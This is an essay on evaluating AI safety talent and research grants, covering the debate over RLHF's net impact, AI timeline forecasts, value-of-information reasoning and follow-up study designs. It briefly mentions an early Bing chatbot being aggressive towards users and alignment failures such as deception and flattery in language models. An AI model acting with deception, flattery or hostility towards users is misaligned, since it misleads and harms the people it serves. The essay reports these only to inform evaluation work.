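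Investors also have no reason to worry about harm. If one project has a 3% chance of doing $1 million of good, and another has the same chance of good plus a 3% chance of doing $1 million of harm, their certificates are worth the same, even though the second project's expected value to the world is zero. A funder can refuse prizes to projects that were dangerous from the start, but only if the judges agree on which ones were.

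### When experts disagree about whether a success was good

The 2017 work on learning from human preferences, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is now widely used, but researchers still disagree about whether it made AI safer. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) stands by his reasons for working on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. He doesn't think all RLHF research is beneficial, but he isn't persuaded that it did more harm than good by making AI more profitable.

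In the comments on Christiano's post, a critic estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and attributed most of its success to RLHF. Christiano replied that training on good examples of dialogue would have worked about as well. He accepted that ChatGPT might have added $10 billion to total AI investment of $200–500 billion, but thought that not releasing it would have delayed advanced AI by only one to four weeks. The critic thought the $10 billion was three to five times as effective at speeding up AI as other AI investment.

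Even the smaller estimate implies the loss of years of safety work. If a thousand people work on AI safety, the field loses roughly 77 person-years of work if advanced AI arrives four weeks sooner, and roughly 19 if it arrives one week sooner. By this measure, RLHF research was a net benefit only if it contributed more than that to safety. The loss could be larger if the field would have grown by the time of the lost weeks.

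The critic also argued that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers' work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm. Christiano answered that bringing something forward matters even if it would have happened later, and that any harm must be weighed against the benefits. I think he is right, but by the same reasoning, if RLHF was bound to arrive soon, the early researchers deserve less credit for whatever safety it provided as well as less blame for speeding up AI. Another comment points out that much of the follow-up research started working only once models were larger than GPT-3, so researchers could have worked on something else in the meantime.

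Some parts of the dispute are testable. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot was notoriously aggressive towards users. The critic thought Microsoft had trained it without RLHF and predicted that the company would need RLHF to fix it. If that prediction came true, it would show that RLHF was commercially valuable, but not how soon someone else would have developed it or whether the safety benefits outweighed the lost time. More years of observation won't settle those questions, because they depend on what would have happened if RLHF hadn't been developed when it was.

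A funder can still prepare for such disputes before making a grant. It can write down what would count as harm, such as companies using the research mainly to release products sooner, and ask someone who expects harm to make a forecast too. It can then calculate the grant's value under both views. These steps matter most for a portfolio that depends on rare successes. If one in three large successes does as much harm as each of the others does good, their combined value is a third of what it would be if they all did good, even though the number of hits is the same.

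## When should a funder check results, and what should it do with partial answers?

Waiting gives better evidence about almost any grant, but alignment research has a **deadline**, the uncertain date after which further research would no longer affect how advanced AI turns out. A funder who waits for complete results may get them too late to use them.

### Results that arrive too late

A simple model shows how much a deadline costs. Suppose a result takes *L* years to arrive on average and the deadline is *H* years away on average. If both times follow exponential distributions, each event has a constant hazard, 1/*L* a year for the result and 1/*H* a year for the deadline. The chance that the result comes first is its share of the combined hazard:

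Pr(result in time) = (1/*L*) / (1/*L* + 1/*H*) = *H*/(*H* + *L*)

The share of results that arrive in time falls from 71% with a two-year delay and a deadline five years away to 38% with a five-year delay and a deadline three years away.

| Average delay | Deadline 1 year away on average | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 67% | 86% | 91% | 95% |
| 2 years | 33% | 60% | 71% | 83% |
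| 5 years | 17% | 38% | 50% | 67% |

A nearer deadline hurts slow work most. If *H* falls from ten years to one, work with a six-month delay loses 30% of the results that would have arrived in time, and work with a five-year delay loses 75%.

The value of a programme that trains people depends on how many years they work before the deadline, as well as on whether they arrive in time. Under a constant hazard, someone who arrives in time has another *H* years left on average, so the expected work per person is *H*²/(*H* + *L*) years if they stay. With a two-year delay, halving *H* from 5 to 2.5 years lowers the share who arrive in time from 71% to 56%, but cuts the expected work per person by more than half, from 3.6 years to 1.4.

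The model is crude because it gives late results no value and lets some results arrive almost immediately, which can't happen when the career path includes a PhD. If every result took exactly five years, only 37% would arrive before a deadline that is five years away on average, compared with 50% in the table.

*L* and *H* may also shrink together, and then the share arriving in time may hardly change. Kairos's estimate for its best participants fell from about two years to seven months, comparing midpoints. That drop would offset a fall in *H* from five years to about a year and a half, but not for slower participants.

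### How far away is the deadline?

Nobody can observe *H*, so a funder has to infer it from the pace of AI progress. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's **time horizon**, which is how long a skilled human needs for the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that time horizons on mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold a year, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours.

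METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human completion times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though that is only about four months of progress at METR's pace.

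A larger doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use their models internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 and 41 times as long as those the companies' own data support. If models improve at real work as fast as they do on METR's tasks, gaps of this size put their performance on real work about a year and a half behind. Naam thinks they are improving more slowly at real work, which would make the lag grow. He also discusses objections, including that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google and that some of the internal tasks may be impossible.

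METR separately estimates that research at Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (discussed in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR thinks AI accounts for most of the increase.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts mainly because of that study. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term means roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

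People at the AI companies give similar dates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision. Lermen (2026) cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who gave a 60% chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028. These people have inside knowledge, but they also have a commercial interest in making their products sound powerful.

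None of these dates is the deadline itself, because alignment research could still matter after AI systems can do research, especially if governments or companies slow development. But a funder who thinks the deadline has a 50% chance of falling within 18 months should use an *H* of about 2.2 years (1.5/ln 2). Even a two-year delay would then make nearly half of all results late.

A funder who is unsure which forecast to believe should calculate the share of results expected to arrive in time under each one, then average those shares. Averaging the deadlines first overstates how much slow work will arrive in time. Suppose *H* is equally likely to be one year or 15. With a five-year delay, 17% of results arrive in time if *H* is one year and 75% if it is 15, an average of 46%. Using the average *H* of eight years would give 62%. The funder should also repeat the calculation at every renewal,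 since even a careful group of forecasters can evidently change its forecast by a year or more within three months.

### What would a new researcher add?

Automated research could change the value of a trained person before any deadline arrives. Anthropic set AI agents to find training methods that reduce ten common alignment failures, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best method beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers, and giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't help. The test covered well-understood failures that are easy to score and excluded work that is hard to supervise.

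AI does worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At OpenAI, people still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

This difference fits a division in Cotton-Barratt's *Three types of automated alignment work* (2026). He expects AI agents to take over designing and running experiments fairly soon, but he considers deciding what to aim for, including designing benchmarks, harder to automate. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (2026), frmsaul likewise expects people to keep choosing which measures are worth improving after AI does most of the improving.

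A made-up team illustrates how this could change the value of training. Each project takes two weeks of direction and ten weeks of execution. One senior researcher has 40 weeks a year for direction, and two juniors each have 40 weeks for execution.

| | People do the execution | AI does the execution |
|---|---|---|
| Projects finished in a year | 8 | 20 |
| Added by another junior who only executes | 4 | 0 |
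| Added by another person who only directs | 0 | 20 |

*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) draws a strong conclusion from the same reasoning, that funders should stop paying for the capacity to implement other people's ideas. The table makes his case look stronger than it is because it leaves out the time someone must spend checking the AI's work. If checking took two weeks per project and a junior could do it, the team would need one junior to reach 20 projects.

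Managers who hire for AI safety organisations expect demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years, but for now they mostly want people who can quickly run experiments on an established research agenda. A programme that trains such people could therefore report excellent placements just before demand for them falls. Evaluators should record both whether alumni have jobs and what they do in them, including whether they choose research questions or direct the work of other people or AI systems.

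### Paying now and learning later

In reply to the 2026 audit of 17 programmes, a MATS representative said that MATS's most important results typically appear 6 to 18 months after the programme. These include new organisations, senior placements and field-defining research. He called this a long time to wait when advanced AI may be only a few years away and "every MATS cohort counts".

One critic of the audit, drawing on experience in global health, thought 18 months was too short. He or she said it might take three to five years of follow-up, which is common in that field, to tell whether a programme has accelerated careers. The audit's author replied to the point about urgency that studying past applicants doesn't slow anything down.

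Both sides are right, because some studies require postponing a programme and others don't. Postponing a programme for one year to wait for evidence loses 1 − e^(−1/*H*) of its expected value, which is 18% if *H* is five years and 39% if it is two. But MATS has run since the winter of 2021–22, and three years have already passed for people who applied before December 2023. An evaluator could collect their outcomes in weeks while the current cohort carries on. The main weakness is that these applicants entered a different job market, before AI could do much of the work.

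Another commenter argued that nobody should spend money on measuring whether young programmes work, because they plainly do, and that the money should go to a talented manager with a short-term performance target. This assumes what an evaluation would test. It would also reward the manager for anything that helps meet the target, as in the interview-coaching example.

### Would any result change the grant?

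A study is worth paying for only if some possible result would change what the funder does. The study's **value of information** is the expected value of the funder's best decision after seeing the result, minus the expected value of its best decision without it.

Suppose a funder is about to give a programme $5 million. It thinks there is a 70% chance that the programme is strong and would do as much good as $8 million spent on the next-best option, and a 30% chance that it is weak and would do as much as $1 million. The grant is worth $5.9 million on average, which is more than it costs, so the funder would make it.

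Suppose a study would give a bad result for 80% of weak programmes and, by mistake, for 10% of strong ones. After a bad result, the grant would be worth $2.6 million on average, so the funder would spend the $5 million elsewhere. Using the study to decide is worth $6.65 million on average, which is $750,000 more than deciding without it, so the funder should pay up to $750,000 for the study.

If the funder had started 95% sure the programme was strong, the same study would be worth nothing. After a bad result, the funder would still be 70% sure and the grant would still be worth $5.9 million, so the funder would make the grant anyway. A funder who can't name a result that would change its decision should either skip the study or design a more accurate one.

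Late results lose value for the same reason as late research. If the funder can use the $750,000 result only after three years, and only if the deadline hasn't passed, the study is worth about $410,000 with an *H* of five years and $170,000 with an *H* of two. A study of past applicants keeps nearly all its value because it takes little time. Results can also arrive too late for a funding decision. Kairos's $50 million covers two years, so a 36-month check on anyone who joins during the grant will come after the decision to renew it.

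The MATS representative asked what a funder would gain from a randomised trial of MATS, and pointed out that most of the alternatives, such as academic grants, already have plenty of money. If the funder will support everything promising whatever the trial shows, the result can't change what it funds. His critic answered that the result could change the programme. MATS might learn, for instance, that it gets people more jobs but not better ones, and adjust its teaching. That is a good answer if MATS would be willing to make the change.

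### Checking more than once

An evaluator who tests a growing dataset every few months and announces the first significant result is more likely to report a false effect than one who tests once. With the usual 5% threshold, a programme that does nothing has a 5% chance of appearing to have an effect in a single test. If the evaluator tests after each of three equal batches of data and stops at the first significant result, the chance rises to 11%. It is 14% with five tests and 19% with ten.

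A **group-sequential** design fixes the number of looks in advance and makes each test strict enough to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. The table gives the *p*-value needed at each of three equally spaced looks under two standard rules.

| | No correction | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| First look | 0.05 | 0.022 | 0.0005 |
| Second look | 0.05 | 0.022 | 0.014 |
| Third look | 0.05 | 0.022 | 0.045 |
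| Overall chance of a false alarm | 11% | 5% | 5% |

The O'Brien–Fleming rule probably suits a funder better. It allows an early announcement only when the evidence is overwhelming, and it keeps the final test almost as lenient as it would be without earlier checks.

Under either rule, a six-month result can't answer a 36-month question, because a lead at month six may only mean that participants entered the field sooner than they otherwise would have. It is better to track one fixed outcome, such as the share of each cohort in the field 18 months after the admission decision, and to update the estimate as each new cohort reaches 18 months. Even then, a study that stops early because the result looks good will tend to overestimate the effect.

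**Bayesian monitoring** replaces the pass-or-fail test with a running estimate. Suppose a funder initially estimates that a programme raises the share in the field by 5 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 10. Suppose also that the programme is worth its cost if the true effect is at least 10 percentage points.

| | Cohort's own result | Updated estimate | Chance the effect is at least 10 points |
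|---|---|---|---|
| Before any data | | 5 ± 10 | 31% |
| After the first cohort | 12 ± 8 | 9.3 ± 6.2 | 45% |
| After the second cohort | 4 ± 8 | 7.3 ± 4.9 | 29% |

Each cohort here has about 80 people on each side of the comparison. The funder can update as often as it likes, because the updated estimate depends only on the starting estimate and the data. But stopping whenever the results look good is still risky, because monthly checks give a programme with no effect more chances to cross a favourable threshold, especially if the starting estimate was generous. The funder should therefore write down the starting estimate and the dates of the checks before any results arrive.

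### A follow-up schedule

The proposed schedule below combines suggestions from several people. It counts all dates from the admission decision, and the evaluator follows accepted applicants and near misses in the same way.

| When | What to record | What it can estimate | Who suggested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Scores, consent to follow-up, outcome definitions | Nothing yet, but it fixes the comparison | The audit's author |
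| 6 months | Job start dates, and a blind expert rating of research | Early differences in speed and research quality | The MATS representative suggested an expert panel |
| 18 months | Full-time work on AI safety, and publications | The effect on entry for people near the cutoff | The audit's author |
| 36 months | Every job's start and end date, and who directs research | Whether early differences last, and whether people stay | The critic who wanted three to five years |

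A commenter who manages technical hiring described a round that failed because the interviewers had different ideas of a strong candidate, and the final scores didn't reflect this disagreement. He suggested that selectors write down their criteria independently and compare them, and that programmes check how much two people's scores for the same application differ. If the criteria change between rounds, an evaluator can't treat a seven in 2026 as equal to a seven in 2027.

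The six-month check should rarely decide whether a programme continues. A five-month fellowship will have ended only weeks earlier, so few fellows will have had time to find a job. The check is more useful for fixing problems, such as a mentor whose fellows produce nothing or a group of applicants whom nobody can trace. Another commenter suggested paying rejected applicants $50 to say what they are doing now. For 200 people that would cost $10,000, which is little compared with the value of a study that could redirect a multimillion-dollar grant.

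At 18 months the funder has a reasonable basis for changing a programme's size. Suppose 52 of 100 accepted applicants are known to be working full time in the field, compared with 40 of 100 near misses, and the evaluator couldn't trace six and 12 people respectively. Alongside the 52% figure, a good report would give the cohort's date, the length of follow-up and the difference of 12 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2 to 26. It would also explain that the difference in this sample could be anywhere from 0 to 18 points, depending on how many of the untraced people work full time in the field.

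With a result this uncertain, the funder could reasonably renew the programme at its current size and wait for the next cohort before doubling or closing it. The funder should have stronger evidence for closing the programme than for holding its budget steady, because staff and mentors who leave may not come back. It should set these rules in advance, so that nobody changes the standard for a programme they like.

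By 36 months, the programme may have changed so much that the results no longer describe it. Kairos had three staff in January 2026, has grown to 12 and aims for 18 by the end of the year. The late results will still show how long people stay in the field and how well the six-month signals predicted their careers, which will help the funder interpret early data from newer cohorts.

### Who should do the evaluating?

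The MATS representative who defended Coefficient Giving's unpublished reviews of MATS on grounds of expertise later clarified that he would prefer an independent review by a capable team. He supports creating a "GiveWell for AI safety" and would fund one himself if it weren't a conflict of interest. He doubts that such a team could hire the right people, since AI safety funders are struggling to recruit grantmakers.

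His critics replied that understanding AI safety and measuring a programme's effect are different skills, and that few people in the field are trained in the second. A grantmaker's job is also to find the best available grants, which is a different task from working out what would have happened without them. A funder can choose sensibly between two programmes without knowing how many people have careers in the field because of either one.

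Grantmakers also have a stake in what an evaluation finds. Asya Bergal moved to Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team full time partly because she thought its work was several times more impactful than the technical grants she also handled. She may well have been right, but a team that joined for that reason will find it hard to conclude that its largest grants did little. Paying an outside evaluator doesn't remove the problem entirely, because one who depends on the same funder for future work has a reason to judge its grants favorably.

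Whether a review is published matters as much as who writes it. Applicants could use a public review to choose a programme, other donors could check the reasoning, and programmes could learn from one another's failures. One commenter suggested that Coefficient Giving start by publishing its own analyses of grants above $10 million, which he thought would be much better than nothing. But publishing the exact criteria might encourage programmes to aim for them, and some evidence is confidential. Bergal, for example, can't share individual answers to the funder's surveys.

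METR's work at Anthropic is a partial model for how an outside evaluator could read Coefficient Giving's internal reviews. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the published report, but METR kept the right to disclose the removals and to say whether its findings depended on the missing information. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss. However, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and readers have to trust METR's account of it.

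The funder could also divide the work. Someone outside the organisation could trace accepted and rejected applicants and publish the placement figures. The funder's specialists could then judge the research, ideally without knowing which programme each piece came from.

Comparing programmes would also require them to use the same definitions. Coefficient Giving says it is considering a project to set clearer standards for how the career programmes it funds monitor outcomes. Kairos is piloting Talent Commons, a database of programme participants and job applicants who agree to share their information, and hopes it could eventually track the impact of field-building. Programmes might then not each have to search for the same people. But people can opt out, and those who have left the field have the least reason to stay in the database. Kairos would also be running the database used to measure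 its own programmes, so an outside evaluator should be able to check a random sample of the records. The sample should include people who opted out, if they consent to a separate follow-up.
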